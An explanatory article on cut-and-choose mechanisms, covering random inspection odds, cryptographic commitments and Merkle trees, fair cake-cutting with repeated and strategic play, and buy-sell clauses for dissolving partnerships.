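# Cut-and-choose and related mechanisms: fair agreement and verification when parties do not know which outcome they will get

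## Why not knowing one's own outcome can keep a party honest

Cut-and-choose lets two parties who do not trust each other divide something fairly, or settle whether a claim is true, without a judge. One party first fixes a division, an offer, a batch of sealed items or a record of work. The other party, or a lottery, then decides which part of it counts. In the familiar version, two children share a cake by having one cut it and the other pick a piece. Cryptographers took up the idea in the 1970s, and researchers have since applied it, or something close to it, to electronic cash, nuclear warhead inspections and checks on AI systems.

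Suppose a supplier sells 100 sealed boxes of sterile dressings. Opening a box ruins the dressings, so the buyer chooses ten boxes to open and inspect, and keeps the other 90. A dishonest supplier would like to put good dressings in the ten boxes the buyer will open and cheap ones in the rest. But it sealed every box before the buyer chose, so any box it filled with cheap dressings could be one the buyer opens.

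### Commit, select, then check or allot

First, the committing party (here the supplier) fixes its offer, items or record so that it cannot change them later. The selecting party (here the buyer) then announces a selection, which cryptographers call the challenge. Finally, either someone checks the selected items or the parties receive the shares the selection gives them. When the committing party is trying to establish a claim, it is usually called the prover, and the party that tests the claim is called the verifier.

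People use this sequence to get a fair share, as with the cake, where nobody inspects anything and the selection only determines who gets which piece. They also use it to test a claim, such as "all 100 boxes are good", when checking the whole claim would be impractical or reveal too much. A less obvious use is to keep people cooperating until the end. If two parties exchange information over many rounds and both know which round is the last, each is tempted to quit just before it. If neither can tell which round carries the real information, a party that quits early will probably get nothing.

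It matters whether an opponent or a lottery selects the piece. Suppose two children value a cake in the same way. A cutter who divides it 60–40 will get 40 percent, because the chooser takes the bigger piece. The cutter can only improve its worst case by making the smaller piece bigger, which leads to an even cut. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, writes in his lecture slides *Cut and Choose* that a cutter who cuts unevenly *might* end up with less than an honest one. This loss isn't certain because tastes differ, and the chooser may want the piece that the cutter likes less.

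If a coin decides who gets which piece, a cutter who divides 60–40 gets 60 half the time and 40 half the time, which averages 50. A 90–10 cut also averages 50, so a cutter who cares only about the average has no reason to cut evenly. Not knowing one's outcome therefore keeps a party honest only if the selecting party picks against the committing party, the committing party dislikes risk, or the bad outcome hurts more than the good one helps. Random inspections rely on the last condition, since a supplier saves a little on each bad box that gets through but loses a lot when the buyer finds one. The theory of cheaters who fear being caught covers how large that loss must be.

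### What has to hold

The procedure works only under certain conditions, and the boxes make it fairly easy to see why.

- The commitment binds. If the supplier can swap a box after the buyer has pointed at it, the inspection is worthless.
- The committing party can neither predict nor influence the selection. A buyer who always opens the top layer, or who lets the supplier's driver suggest a few boxes, has shown the supplier where to put the good dressings.
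- The committing party has no other way to tell in advance which items the buyer will check. The buyer may draw ten serial numbers with perfect fairness and still fail here, if it draws them before packing day and somebody leaks the list.
- The list of items is complete. A buyer who samples from 100 boxes learns nothing about another 20 that the supplier sent to a different warehouse.
- A failed check has a consequence. If the supplier merely replaces each bad box that the buyer finds, it loses almost nothing by trying.

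With the cake, the procedure itself penalizes an uneven cut by leaving the cutter with the small piece. The security writer Bruce Schneier uses the cake as his first example of a "self-enforcing protocol", one in which the parties need no trusted third party because cheating gains them nothing. He also concedes, in Schneier on Security's *Self-Enforcing Protocols*, that one child can still punch the other and take the whole cake. An inspection offers even less built-in protection, because finding a bad box hurts the supplier only if it breaches a contract, leads to court or loses a customer.

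The argument also depends on the buyer being able to tell a good box from a bad one after opening it. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is obviously true of dressings.

### How much cheating a sample finds

Say there are N items, b of them bad, and the verifier checks c of them at random. The verifier misses the cheating completely only if all c picks land among the N − b good items. Write C(n, c) for the number of different sets of c items that one can draw from n. There are C(N − b, c) sets that contain only good items, out of C(N, c) sets in total, so

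chance of missing every bad item = C(N − b, c) / C(N, c).

The detection probability, the chance that at least one bad item turns up, is one minus this.

If one of the 100 boxes is bad and the buyer opens ten, the formula gives 90/100, so the buyer misses the bad box 90% of the time. With ten bad boxes, the chance that the buyer misses all of them falls to (90 × 89 × … × 81) / (100 × 99 × … × 91), or about 33%.

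Often there is no fixed batch. Items arrive in a stream and the verifier checks each of them with some probability p, independently of the rest. Each bad item then gets through with probability 1 − p, and k bad items all get through with probability (1 − p)^k. For a checking rate of 10% the two formulas give similar answers:

| Bad boxes | Chance of missing all of them, opening exactly 10 of 100 | Chance of missing all of them, checking each box with probability 10% |
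|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 58% | 59% |
| 10 | 33% | 35% |
| 20 | 10% | 12% |
| 30 | 2% | 4% |

The chance of catching a bad item depends mostly on the share of bad items and the number of checks, and little on the size of the batch. If 1,000 boxes out of 10,000 are bad and the buyer still opens only ten, the buyer misses all the bad ones about 35% of the time, which is hardly worse than with the small batch. But if only one box out of 10,000 is bad, the buyer misses it 99.9% of the time.

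A verifier who samples will find widespread cheating but mostly miss rare cheating. To have a 95% chance of catching a supplier with ten bad boxes in 100, the buyer must open 25, but if only one box is bad, it must open 95. Whether sampling is good enough depends on which kind of cheating the buyer fears. Opening ten boxes gives decent protection against a supplier who cuts corners on many boxes, but almost none against one who has poisoned a single box.

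One way to guard against a single poisoned box is to open 99 boxes and use the one that remains. A supplier with one bad box then succeeds only 1% of the time, but opening the other 99 ruins them. This makes little sense for dressings but more sense for digital items that cost very little to make.

A cleverer answer is to design the task so that nobody can cheat in just one place. *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988) describes a protocol in which a prover claims to know the solution to a logical puzzle but wants to keep it secret. In each round she commits to a freshly scrambled copy of the puzzle. The verifier then challenges her to show either that the scrambling was genuine or, without revealing how she scrambled it, that the copy has a solution. A prover who does not know the solution can prepare for either challenge but not for both. If she cannot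 predict which one is coming, the verifier catches her at least half the time in each round. She therefore survives k rounds with probability at most 2^−k, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

The arithmetic is the same as for the boxes, but the result looks like the opposite because a false claim puts a flaw into every round. The prover cannot cheat in only one round and play the other 19 honestly, whereas the supplier can choose how many boxes are bad.

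### Commitments, hashes and Merkle trees

The supplier's tape and cardboard stop the supplier from changing the contents and stop the buyer from seeing inside boxes it has not opened. Cryptographers call these properties binding and hiding, and a commitment is any sealed value that has both. Brassard and colleagues illustrate the idea with a prover who writes a 0 or a 1 on the floor and covers it with opaque tape before she lets the verifier look. He cannot read the digit, and she can no longer change it. To open the commitment, she lets him strip off the tape.

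They also require that the verifier learn nothing about the unopened commitments from seeing others opened. Without this, cut-and-choose could not keep secrets, since the verifier always sees some commitments opened while the rest stay sealed.

The earlier report edition of *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1987) uses a sealed envelope instead of the tape. The verifier writes a serial number on the envelope, signs it and hands it back to the prover, who can then keep it but cannot swap it for another without his noticing.

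On a computer, a hash function usually takes the place of the envelope. It is a fixed procedure that turns any file into a short string of digits called a hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and for the functions in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. To commit to a value, a party adds a long random string to it, hashes the result and publishes only the hash. To open the commitment, the party reveals the value and the random string, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. The random string keeps the value hidden, because without it the other party could hash a few likely values, such as "yes" and "no", and see which one matched.

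A long record needs something more compact than one published hash per entry. In a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, the committing party hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. It publishes only the root. To open an entry, it reveals that entry and the neighbouring hash at each level on the way up, and the verifier recomputes the path and checks that it ends at the published root. This takes seven neighbouring hashes for 100 boxes and 20 for a record of a million entries. The other entries stay sealed, provided that each has its own random string. The root fixes what is in the tree but gives no evidence about anything the committing party left out, so the verifier needs other evidence that the list is complete.

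Digital commitments have a weakness that tape on the floor does not. In some schemes that Brassard and colleagues describe, the prover's secret is safe from a verifier with unlimited computing power, but a prover who could solve a certain hard problem, such as factoring a very large number, could open a commitment either way. In others, the prover is bound however much computing power she has, but the verifier could keep a transcript and perhaps decode her secret years later. A method that took two weeks to factor the number would not help a prover, who has to cheat while the protocol is running, but it would be fast enough for a verifier with a stored transcript.

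### How the name travelled

Cut-and-choose is a very old way to divide things. Gasarch traces it to the Bible, where Abraham offers Lot the eastern or the western part of the land and Lot takes the east. *Cake-cutting math offers lessons that go far beyond dessert plates*, from Science News Explores, mentions reports from ancient Greece and dates mathematicians' interest in cake cutting to the 1940s.

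In cryptography, the idea seems to have come before the name. Michael Rabin presented *Digitalized signatures* (1978) at a 1977 Georgia Tech workshop, and later cryptographers credit him with the first use of the technique. In *Demonstrating that a Public Predicate can be Satisfied Without Revealing Any Information About How*, Chaum credits Rabin with the basic method, in which one party commits by showing encrypted forms and the other then chooses between several cases. The paper opens with a 1977 exchange in which Norman Shapiro compares the technique to a proof where the receiver selects one of two cases. Rabin agrees, but adds that "the residue of doubt is provably, negligibly small".

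Rabin's exact use of it is less certain from these later accounts. Crépeau's entry *Cut-and-choose protocol* (2005), in the Encyclopedia of Cryptography and Security, describes a protocol for convincing someone that a number is the product of two primes of a particular kind. The entry notes that the protocol was not zero-knowledge, meaning it could reveal more than the truth of the claim.

In their 1988 paper, Brassard and colleagues call such techniques "cut-and-choose" because each round resembles two children splitting a piece of cake. They name Rabin's as the earliest cryptographic use they know of. The corresponding passage of their 1987 report describes the same rounds and odds without the cake comparison.

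The comparison is a little loose, because a child who chooses a piece of cake eats it, whereas their verifier chooses which question the prover must answer. The sense now common in cryptography is closer to the boxes of dressings. One party constructs several versions of a message, and the other checks some at random and uses the rest (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *The Cut-and-Choose Game and its Application to Cryptographic Protocols*).

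## Dividing a cake: one cuts, the other chooses

Alice cuts a cake into two pieces, Bob takes the one he prefers, and Alice gets the other. The cake can be anything that two people value unevenly and can split at any point, such as land or time on a shared computer. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses a version of this method for the deep seabed. A developed country that wants to mine there must propose an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value. An international authority then picks one part and reserves it for developing countries, and the applicant mines the other.

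### Why each party can secure half

The standard model treats the cake as the line from 0 to 1 and assumes that values are additive, so a piece is worth the sum of its parts. It also assumes that no single point has any value. This rules out indivisible items, such as a cherry, so Alice can always find a cut that leaves exactly the share she wants on each side. For convenience, values are scaled so that the whole cake is worth 1 to each party.

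The proof then takes two lines:

- If Alice makes two pieces that are each worth 1/2 to her, she gets 1/2 whichever one Bob leaves.
- The two pieces are worth 1 to Bob in total, so at least one of them is worth 1/2 or more to him, and he can take it.

Neither party then prefers the other's piece, so the division is envy-free. *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) covers the two-party case in a footnote and is otherwise about larger groups.

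If Alice cuts the cake into two pieces she values equally, she gets half of its value to her whichever piece Bob takes. This holds even if he chooses at random, out of spite, or with full knowledge of her tastes. With any other cut, he can leave her with less than half.

The guarantee of half the value to each party depends on additivity. Suppose Bob wants a field for an airstrip that needs its full length. If Alice cuts the field across the middle, both halves are useless to him. *Guarantees in Fair Division* (2019) gives the general rule for such preferences. The cutter can secure the less valuable piece of whichever division makes that piece worth the most to her. The chooser can count only on the better piece of whichever division suits him worst. With additive values, both amounts are 1/2.

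### What Alice knows about Bob

Suppose Alice cares only about length. Bob values only one half of the cake, either the left or the right, and likes every part of that half equally. If Alice cuts at 1/2, Bob takes the half he likes. Her piece is worth 1/2 to her and his is worth 1 to him, so the division is envy-free but unequal.

Suppose she believes that Bob wants the left half, so she cuts just past 1/4. If she is right, the left piece holds slightly more than half of what he values, so he takes it and she gets nearly 3/4. If he actually wants the right half, everything he values is in the right piece, so he takes that one and she gets just over 1/4.

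| Where Alice cuts | If Bob wants the left half | If Bob wants the right half |
|---|---|---|
| At 1/2 | Alice 1/2, Bob 1 | Alice 1/2, Bob 1 |
| Just past 1/4 | Alice nearly 3/4, Bob just over 1/2 | Alice just over 1/4, Bob 1 |
| Just short of 3/4 | Alice just over 1/4, Bob 1 | Alice nearly 3/4, Bob just over 1/2 |

Let q be the probability that Bob wants the left half. Cutting just past 1/4 gives Alice about

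(3/4)q + (1/4)(1 − q) = 1/4 + q/2

on average, which is more than 1/2 whenever q is more than 1/2. If q is below 1/2, she should gamble the other way and cut just short of 3/4. At exactly 1/2, every cut between 1/4 and 3/4 gives her the same average, just as it does when a coin decides who gets which piece.

Alice can therefore guarantee herself half, whatever Bob wants and whatever she believes about him. But whether she cuts evenly depends on what she doesn't know about him. *Non-Exploitable Protocols for Repeated Cake Cutting* (Tamuz, Vardi and Ziani, 2018) derives the even cut from the usual assumption in this field, that each party maximizes its worst possible outcome. Under that assumption, Alice cuts at 1/2 unless she is certain of Bob's taste. If she instead maximizes her average outcome, she will cut unevenly even when she is only 51% confident of his taste.

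Bob gets at least half in all of these cases, but when Alice guesses right, she takes the extra value he would have gotten from an even cut.

An even division can also leave Bob with only half the cake's value to him. Suppose Alice makes two cuts and offers him either the middle of the cake, from 1/4 to 3/4, or the two ends together. Both options are worth 1/2 to her and 1/2 to Bob, whichever half of the cake he likes. Compared with a single cut at 1/2, she gains nothing and he loses half his value, so cut-and-choose can be wasteful even though it prevents envy.

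### Cutters who are unsure

In practice, the cutter usually has some idea of the chooser's tastes but isn't sure of them. *Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2022) analyses this case with several goods instead of a single cake. The cutter knows what each good is worth to him and has a probability distribution for what it is worth to the chooser. He can split each good between two piles in any proportion, and she takes the pile she prefers.

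If the cutter knew the chooser's tastes exactly, his best plan would be to rank the goods by the ratio of his value to hers, keep those with high ratios, and leave just enough in the other pile for her to take it. He would need to split at most one good.

When the cutter is unsure of the chooser's values, the natural substitute is the ratio of his value to her *expected* value. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that if his uncertainty about each good is symmetric around its average, as with a bell curve, the cutter can get more than half on average unless this ratio is the same for every good. The two halves of Alice's cake follow the same pattern, although the theorem doesn't formally cover them. Each half is worth 1/2 to her, while Bob's expected values for them are q and 1 − q, so the ratios match only when q is exactly 1/2. Such exact matches are rare, so a cutter who cares only about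 the average should hardly ever cut evenly.

However, the best uneven division is often a hedge against uncertainty about the chooser's tastes. In one example from Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, the divider loves the filling of a cake and suspects that the chooser values both the icing and the cherry highly. He should aim to keep all the filling, 59% of the icing and 31% of the cherry. Because the chooser's pile contains some of both the icing and the cherry, an unexpected dislike of one is less likely to make her take the pile he wants. In another example with six goods, the divider splits five of them between the piles, and the chooser takes the pile he wants only about 8% of the time.

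A risk-averse divider gives away more so that the chooser is less likely to take the pile he wants. In an example with four goods, risk aversion lowers that chance from about 30% to about 4%. His division moves somewhat closer to an even split, but he still leaves at least one good whole whenever he can get more than half.

### Playing again tomorrow

If Alice and Bob divide an identical cake every day, Alice learns about Bob's preferences from his choices. On the first day she cuts at 1/2 and sees him take the left piece. From then on she cuts just past 1/4 and gets nearly 3/4 of the cake each day by her valuation, while the value to Bob of his piece drops from 1 to just over 1/2.

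Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024) study this game in *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting*. Their Bob can have almost any taste, provided that he puts some value on every part of the cake. (The Bob who cares nothing for half of it is a limiting case.) Bob's midpoint is the point where a cut would make the two pieces equally valuable to him. If he takes the left piece, his midpoint must lie to the left of Alice's cut, so she makes her next cut in the middle of the stretch that is still possible. That stretch halves each day. After ten days it is about a thousandth of the cake, and she can cut right beside his midpoint for the rest of the game.

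Her regret is her total shortfall compared with a cutter who knew Bob's midpoint from the start. If Bob always takes his favourite piece, her regret over T days grows only in proportion to log T.

But Bob can lie by taking the piece he values less, and he loses little by doing so when the cut is near his midpoint. If he wants only the left half of the cake and Alice cuts at 0.26, the left piece is worth 0.52 to him and the right piece 0.48. If he takes the right piece, he loses 0.04, while Alice loses 0.48 because she gets 0.26 of the cake instead of 0.74.

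Alice can respond by cutting many times at each of several test points and following the majority of Bob's answers, leaving some margin in case he lied near his midpoint. How well this works depends on how much he is willing to sacrifice. Brânzei and colleagues assume that his total sacrifice grows no faster than T^α, where 0 ≤ α < 1. If Alice knows α, she can hold her regret to about T^((α+1)/2), up to a logarithmic factor, and no strategy does much better. So even if Bob will give up only a fixed total amount (α = 0), he can raise her regret from about log T to about √T. If she doesn't know α, she can still keep her regret to about T/log T, a share of the total that shrinks very slowly as T grows.

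Bob can also gain directly by lying. Tamuz and colleagues describe a chooser who values the stretch from 0.4 to 0.5 almost as much as everything from 0.5 to 1, and puts no value on the rest. The first cut is at 0.5, and he knows that the next cut will be 0.1 closer to the side he takes. If he honestly takes the right-hand piece, he gets about 1.1 over the two days. If he takes the left-hand piece, the next cut falls at 0.4, the right-hand piece then holds everything he values, and he gets about 1.5.

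Bob can even hold Alice to about half. He divides the cake into √T intervals that he values equally, and each time her cut falls in an interval, he takes the opposite side from the one he took the last time it fell there. If he simply alternated every day, Alice would know which side he was going to take and could leave him a sliver. Brânzei and colleagues prove that Bob's strategy gives him an average of at least 1/2 − 1/√T, which is 0.49 over 10,000 days, and that Alice's average exceeds 1/2 by at most a constant divided by √T. The constant is larger when the parties' tastes are more uneven. But Bob also gets only about half. If Alice was going to cut at 1/2 every day, he gives up half his value, and if she was going to exploit him, he would have got about half anyway, so the strategy seems more useful as a threat than as a way to get more cake.

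Alice has a strategy that does the same to Bob, at least in theory. After t days her average is at least 1/2 − 4/√(t − 1), and his is at most 1/2 + (5Δ + 11)/ln(2t/5), where Δ is a cap on how concentrated either party's value can be in a short stretch of cake. Even when Δ is 1, its minimum, Bob's bound stays above 1, the most he can ever average, for roughly 200 trillion days, so the theorem limits his average only in the very long run.

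More cuts can give Alice better divisions to offer. If she likes both ends of the cake and Bob likes the middle, two cuts let her offer him the middle and keep both ends. But Brânzei and Phillips (2026), in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, find that she learns much more slowly when she can make more cuts. With a fixed number of cuts, two or more, her regret grows roughly like √T even if Bob never lies. If she can divide the cake in any way, her regret grows at least as fast as T/(log T)² for any strategy that doesn't use randomness. Each day she learns only which of two pieces Bob prefers, and this tells her little when the pieces can have complicated shapes.

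### Forcing the cutter to guess

Tamuz and colleagues change the rules to protect a chooser who meets a different cutter each day, when each cutter can see the chooser's earlier picks. Under ordinary cut-and-choose, the second cutter can repeat the first cut and know which piece the chooser will take. The researchers call a protocol non-exploitable if no cutter can ever be sure which piece a chooser who always takes his favourite will pick.

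One of their protocols needs three cuts a day. On the first day, the rules require a cut at 0.5, and the cutter adds one on each side, say at 0.4 and 0.6. The chooser, Bob, then picks between two sets of alternate slices, one made up of 0 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.6, and the other made up of the rest. A cutter who values slices by length is indifferent between the sets, since each totals half the cake. If Bob prefers the left half of the cake, he takes the first set.

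On the second day, the rules force a cut at 0.55, the middle of the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, which Bob took on the first day. The new cutter cannot rule out that Bob values only a tiny piece just to the left of 0.55, or only one just to the right. Bob would have made the same choice on the first day in either case, but his choice now depends on which piece he values. Each later forced cut also splits an interval that Bob has taken every day so far, so the same uncertainty remains.

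But this only prevents a cutter from being certain that she will gain an advantage. Suppose the second cutter values length and believes, like Alice, that Bob wants either the whole left half or the whole right half. She has learned from his first choice that he wants the left. She can cut at 0.26 and 0.56, and Bob will take the slices from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.55 to 0.56, which leaves her with 0.73 of the cake. She would regret this only if Bob were the strange chooser who cares about tiny pieces near 0.55. The protocol works against cutters who plan for the worst case, but it does little against a cutter with accurate beliefs about the chooser. Tamuz and colleagues list such partial knowledge among the open problems.

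The protocol also has to adapt to Bob's choices. If the rules fix the forced cuts in advance, the number of cuts per day on a one-dimensional cake has to grow with the length of the game.

### Who would rather cut?

Cut-and-choose treats the two parties differently, so they may argue about who cuts. If both play it safe, choosing is better, because the cutter gets exactly half the cake's value by their own estimate and the chooser gets at least half by theirs. Cutting is better if the cutter knows the chooser's taste. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser quote Nicolò and Yu's remark that although the outcome is free of envy, "the chooser envies the role of the divider."

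Between these extremes, which role is better depends on the number of goods. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser calculate what each party can expect when their values for each good are random numbers between 0 and 1, so that half of everything is worth 0.25 per good on average. With two goods, the chooser expects about 0.381 per good and the divider about 0.264. With very many goods, the divider expects 0.375 and the chooser only 0.25. The chooser's likes and dislikes roughly cancel out over a large pile, so the divider can predict her decision without knowing her taste for any particular good. With 100 goods, he typically puts his 45 favourites in one pile and the remaining 55 in the other, and she takes his favourites only 4% of the time. Business partners with a buy-sell clause face the same question of which role is better.

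The obvious remedy is to toss a coin for the roles. This gives both parties the same chance of getting the better role, though one of them still ends up with the worse one.

Another remedy removes the roles. Each party secretly marks their own midpoint, someone cuts the cake between the two marks, and each party gets the piece containing their own mark, so both get at least half by their own valuation. In the running example, Alice marks 1/2 and Bob, if he likes the left half, marks 1/4. If the cut goes halfway between the marks, at 3/8, Alice gets 5/8 of the cake, and Bob's piece is worth 3/4 to him. They would get the same amounts on average by tossing a coin for the role and then cutting honestly, but here the result doesn't depend on a coin toss.

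With half-marks, a party that knows the other's taste can still gain by placing its mark right next to the other's, as *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares* (2017) points out for a similar procedure. If Alice expects Bob to mark 1/4, she can mark 0.26 and get about 0.745 instead of 0.625. If he likes the right half and marks 3/4, the cut falls at 0.505, and she gets 0.505 instead of 0.625. She stands to gain or lose 0.12, so the gamble is again worth taking when q is above 1/2, but the stakes are about half what they were when she did the cutting.

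### Three or more parties

A guaranteed fair share is easier to extend to larger groups than envy-freeness. In a version by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, one party divides and the rest choose, and each of n parties can still secure 1/n of the cake. But if Alice cuts a cake into thirds, Bob and Carol may want the same piece, and whoever misses out may envy the other even with a fair third. Ye and Bai recount that Selfridge and Conway independently solved the three-party case in the 1960s. *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol* (Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016) gave the first method for any n in which n alone limits the number of questions about tastes, but the limit was a tower of six n's, each the exponent of the one below. Ye and Bai have reduced this to 2^n times a power of n. *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) uses randomness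 to bring the expected number down to about n^30, which is a big theoretical advance but still far too many questions for practical use. These methods may give a party several scattered slices. If each share has to be a single slice, no method that always finishes can guarantee exact envy-freeness for three or more parties, although *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (2026) gives a fast way to get very close with five. All these counts are for parties who answer truthfully, so they don't show what someone could gain by lying.

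## Setting terms before knowing which side one will be on

Alice and Bob own equal halves of a firm and no longer want to run it together. Splitting the firm would ruin it, so one of them has to buy the other out. Many partnership contracts set the price with a buy-sell clause, also called a Texas shootout. One partner names a price for a half share, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. The US judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in a 2002 ruling that the prospect of having to take either side "keeps the first mover honest" (quoted in Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009, *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*).

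### Naming the price

Suppose Alice and Bob each own half of a firm that is worth 100 to Alice and 80 to Bob. If Alice sets the price of a half at 50, she ends up with 50 whatever Bob does, because either he pays her 50 for her half, or she pays him 50 for his and owns a firm worth 100. Any other price could leave her with less. At 55, Bob would sell and she would end up with 45. At 35, he would buy and she would end up with 35.

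If Alice knows that the firm is worth only 80 to Bob, she can do better, like a cutter who knows the chooser's taste. She names a price just over 40. Bob gets slightly more by selling than by buying, so he sells, and she ends up with nearly 60.

| Who names the price | Price for a half share | Alice ends up with | Bob ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, playing safe | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Alice, knowing Bob's value | Just over 40 | Nearly 60 | Just over 40 |
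| Bob, playing safe | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Bob, knowing Alice's value | Just under 50 | Just over 50 | Nearly 50 |

The two amounts add up to 100 in every row because Alice, who values the firm more, always gets it. Problems arise when the partner who names the price has only a rough idea of the other's value. Preston McAfee's *Amicable Divorce* (1992) analyses this case, and Van Essen and Wooders's *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose* (2024) works through an example in which each partner's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100.

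In that example, Bob sells at price p if his value is below 2p, which has probability 2p/100. Alice's average result is therefore

(100 − p)(2p/100) + p(1 − 2p/100) = 3p − p²/25,

which is highest when p is 37.5. That price gives her 56.25 on average, compared with a certain 50 if she plays safe. But if Bob's value is in fact 80, he buys at 37.5. He ends up with 42.5 and she gets 37.5, so the firm goes to the partner who values it less and 20 is lost.

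In general, a partner with value v should name v/4 + 12.5. Someone who values the firm highly expects to buy and names less than half of their value, while someone who values it little expects to sell and names more than half. Only a partner with a value of 50 names exactly half. Van Essen and Wooders calculate that the resulting mistakes destroy 6.25% of what the partners could gain by ending the partnership, a fairly small loss.

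### Who has to go first?

The partner who invokes the clause usually has to name the price, which is the worse role when neither partner knows the other's value. In the example above, the partner who names the price gets about 27 on average and the other gets about 39, so each would rather wait for the other to invoke the clause. Van Essen and Wooders report that Brown and Van Essen tested this in a 2022 laboratory experiment, where subjects incurred significant waiting costs to avoid naming the price.

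One remedy is to auction the right to choose, which is the better role. *Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Buy/Sell Clauses* (De Frutos and Kittsteiner, 2008) shows that the firm then goes to the partner who values it more. The auction price rises until one partner drops out. That partner has to name the buy-sell price but receives a payment for accepting the worse role.

Van Essen and Wooders propose a simpler mechanism. Both partners write down a price, and a coin toss selects one of the two. The partner who wrote the higher price buys at the selected price. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best plan for a partner with value v is to write v/3 + 8.3, provided the other uses the same formula. Alice writes 41.7 and Bob writes 35, so she buys his half at whichever price is selected. Because both use the same formula, the partner with the higher value always writes the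 higher price.

The coin toss has to come after the partners name their prices. If it comes first, the partner who will name the price goes back to naming v/4 + 12.5, and the other compares that price with half of their own value. The firm can then go to the partner who values it less, as before.

Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, had already proved that equal partners can always transfer the firm to whichever of them values it most, if their values are independent draws from the same distribution and each has enough money. They suggest a sealed-bid game. With two equal partners, the higher bidder gets the firm and pays the other the difference between the two bids. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, Alice would bid 50 and Bob 32, so she would pay him 18 for the firm.

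This is a poor result for Bob, whose half was worth 40 to him. It still made sense for him to join the game, because before he knew Alice's bid he could expect about 49 on average. But the buy-sell clause would have let him secure 40 whatever she did. Sealed bidding avoids waste by giving up that guarantee, so the loser has more reason to complain afterwards.

When partners own unequal shares of a firm, it is harder to ensure that the firm goes to whoever values it most. Cramton and colleagues find that two partners can still ensure this if their possible valuations are evenly spread and neither owns more than about 79% of the firm. If one party owns all of it, no voluntary procedure can guarantee this outcome.

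### When only one partner knows what the firm is worth

So far, the firm has been worth different amounts to Alice and Bob, and each has known their own value. Brooks and colleagues study a firm that is worth the same to both, but only Alice, who runs it, knows how much. They assume it is worth more under one owner than under two. One partner makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buy-sell clause is optional, so this can be a buy-sell offer or an ordinary offer to buy or sell.

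A partner is often more tempted to make an ordinary offer than to name a buy-sell price. Suppose both partners know that the firm is worth nothing while they share it and 2 dollars under one owner. The best buy-sell price gives each of them 1 dollar. But if Alice simply offers Bob a penny for his half, he should accept, because otherwise he keeps half of a worthless firm.

Bob has even less reason to invoke the clause when he doesn't know the firm's value. If he names a middling price, Alice buys when the firm is worth more than that and sells when it is worth less. Brooks and colleagues prove that he always prefers to make an ordinary offer, even though some of those offers will fail and the partnership will continue.

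Alice uses the clause, if at all, only when the firm's value is near the middle of its possible range. An ordinary offer has to persuade Bob that she isn't lying about the value, and it does so best when she offers to sell a nearly worthless firm or buy a very valuable one. For values in between, Bob has to refuse fairly often to keep her honest, so a buy-sell offer, which he can't refuse, becomes attractive. If the shared firm could be worth anything from 0 to 100 and a single owner would add 30, she uses the clause only when the firm is worth between about 42 and 58. If a single owner would add more than about 36, she never uses it.

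This fits what lawyers report. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey by a US association of real estate investment trusts, in which all 33 respondents had such clauses in their agreements and 82% said they rarely or never used them. The survey doesn't show whether the partners avoided the clause or had little occasion to use it. Carlsberg, which shared a Russian brewing venture with Scottish & Newcastle, is a clearer example of avoidance. It joined Heineken in a bid for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle instead of invoking the shootout clause. A Scottish & Newcastle executive complained that Carlsberg wanted to get the venture "on the cheap".

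Brooks and colleagues see a case for making the clause compulsory when the partners have similar abilities and amounts of money. If Alice has to make a buy-sell offer, there is an equilibrium in which she names a fair price and Bob chooses at random between buying and selling. A lower price would save her money when he sold but lose her the same amount when he bought, so on average she would gain nothing.

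### What happened in the laboratory

Brooks and colleagues tested the optional clause on 116 students at the University of Alberta, who played 16 rounds in changing pairs. Each pair owned a firm in equal shares. The firm was worth 150 with probability 3/4 and 400 with probability 1/4, and having a single owner would add 100 to its value. One partner offered to buy, to sell, or to let the other choose (a buy-sell offer), at one of six permitted prices. The theory predicted that nobody would make a buy-sell offer.

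| Who knew the firm's value | Buy-sell offers, firm worth 150 / 400 | Pairs left in joint ownership, firm worth 150 / 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners | 6% / 9% | 14% / 16% |
| Only the partner receiving the offer | 16% / 16% | 24% / 51% |
| Only the partner making the offer | 38% / 28% | 26% / 39% |

Most subjects avoided buy-sell offers, but informed partners made far more of them than the theory predicts. The 51% failure rate is easier to explain. Partners who didn't know the firm's value most often offered to buy the other half for 105. When the firm was worth 400, that half was worth 200 to its owner, so the owner refused every time. The theory is less accurate in the last row, where it predicted that every pair would reach a deal.

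Other experiments made the clause compulsory and compared it with auctions. *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory* (Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal, 2012) used an auction in which the winner's own bid sets the price. Many subjects bid what the firm was worth to them instead of the strategically optimal amount, especially under the buy-sell clause. This helped the firm go to the partner who valued it most, and the clause did slightly better than the auction. *The costs and benefits of symmetry in common-ownership allocation problems* (Brown and Velez, 2016) let partners know each other's values and found a significant advantage for divide-and-choose over the same kind of auction. The failures of divide-and-choose came mostly from subjects rewarding or punishing each other, not from errors of reasoning.

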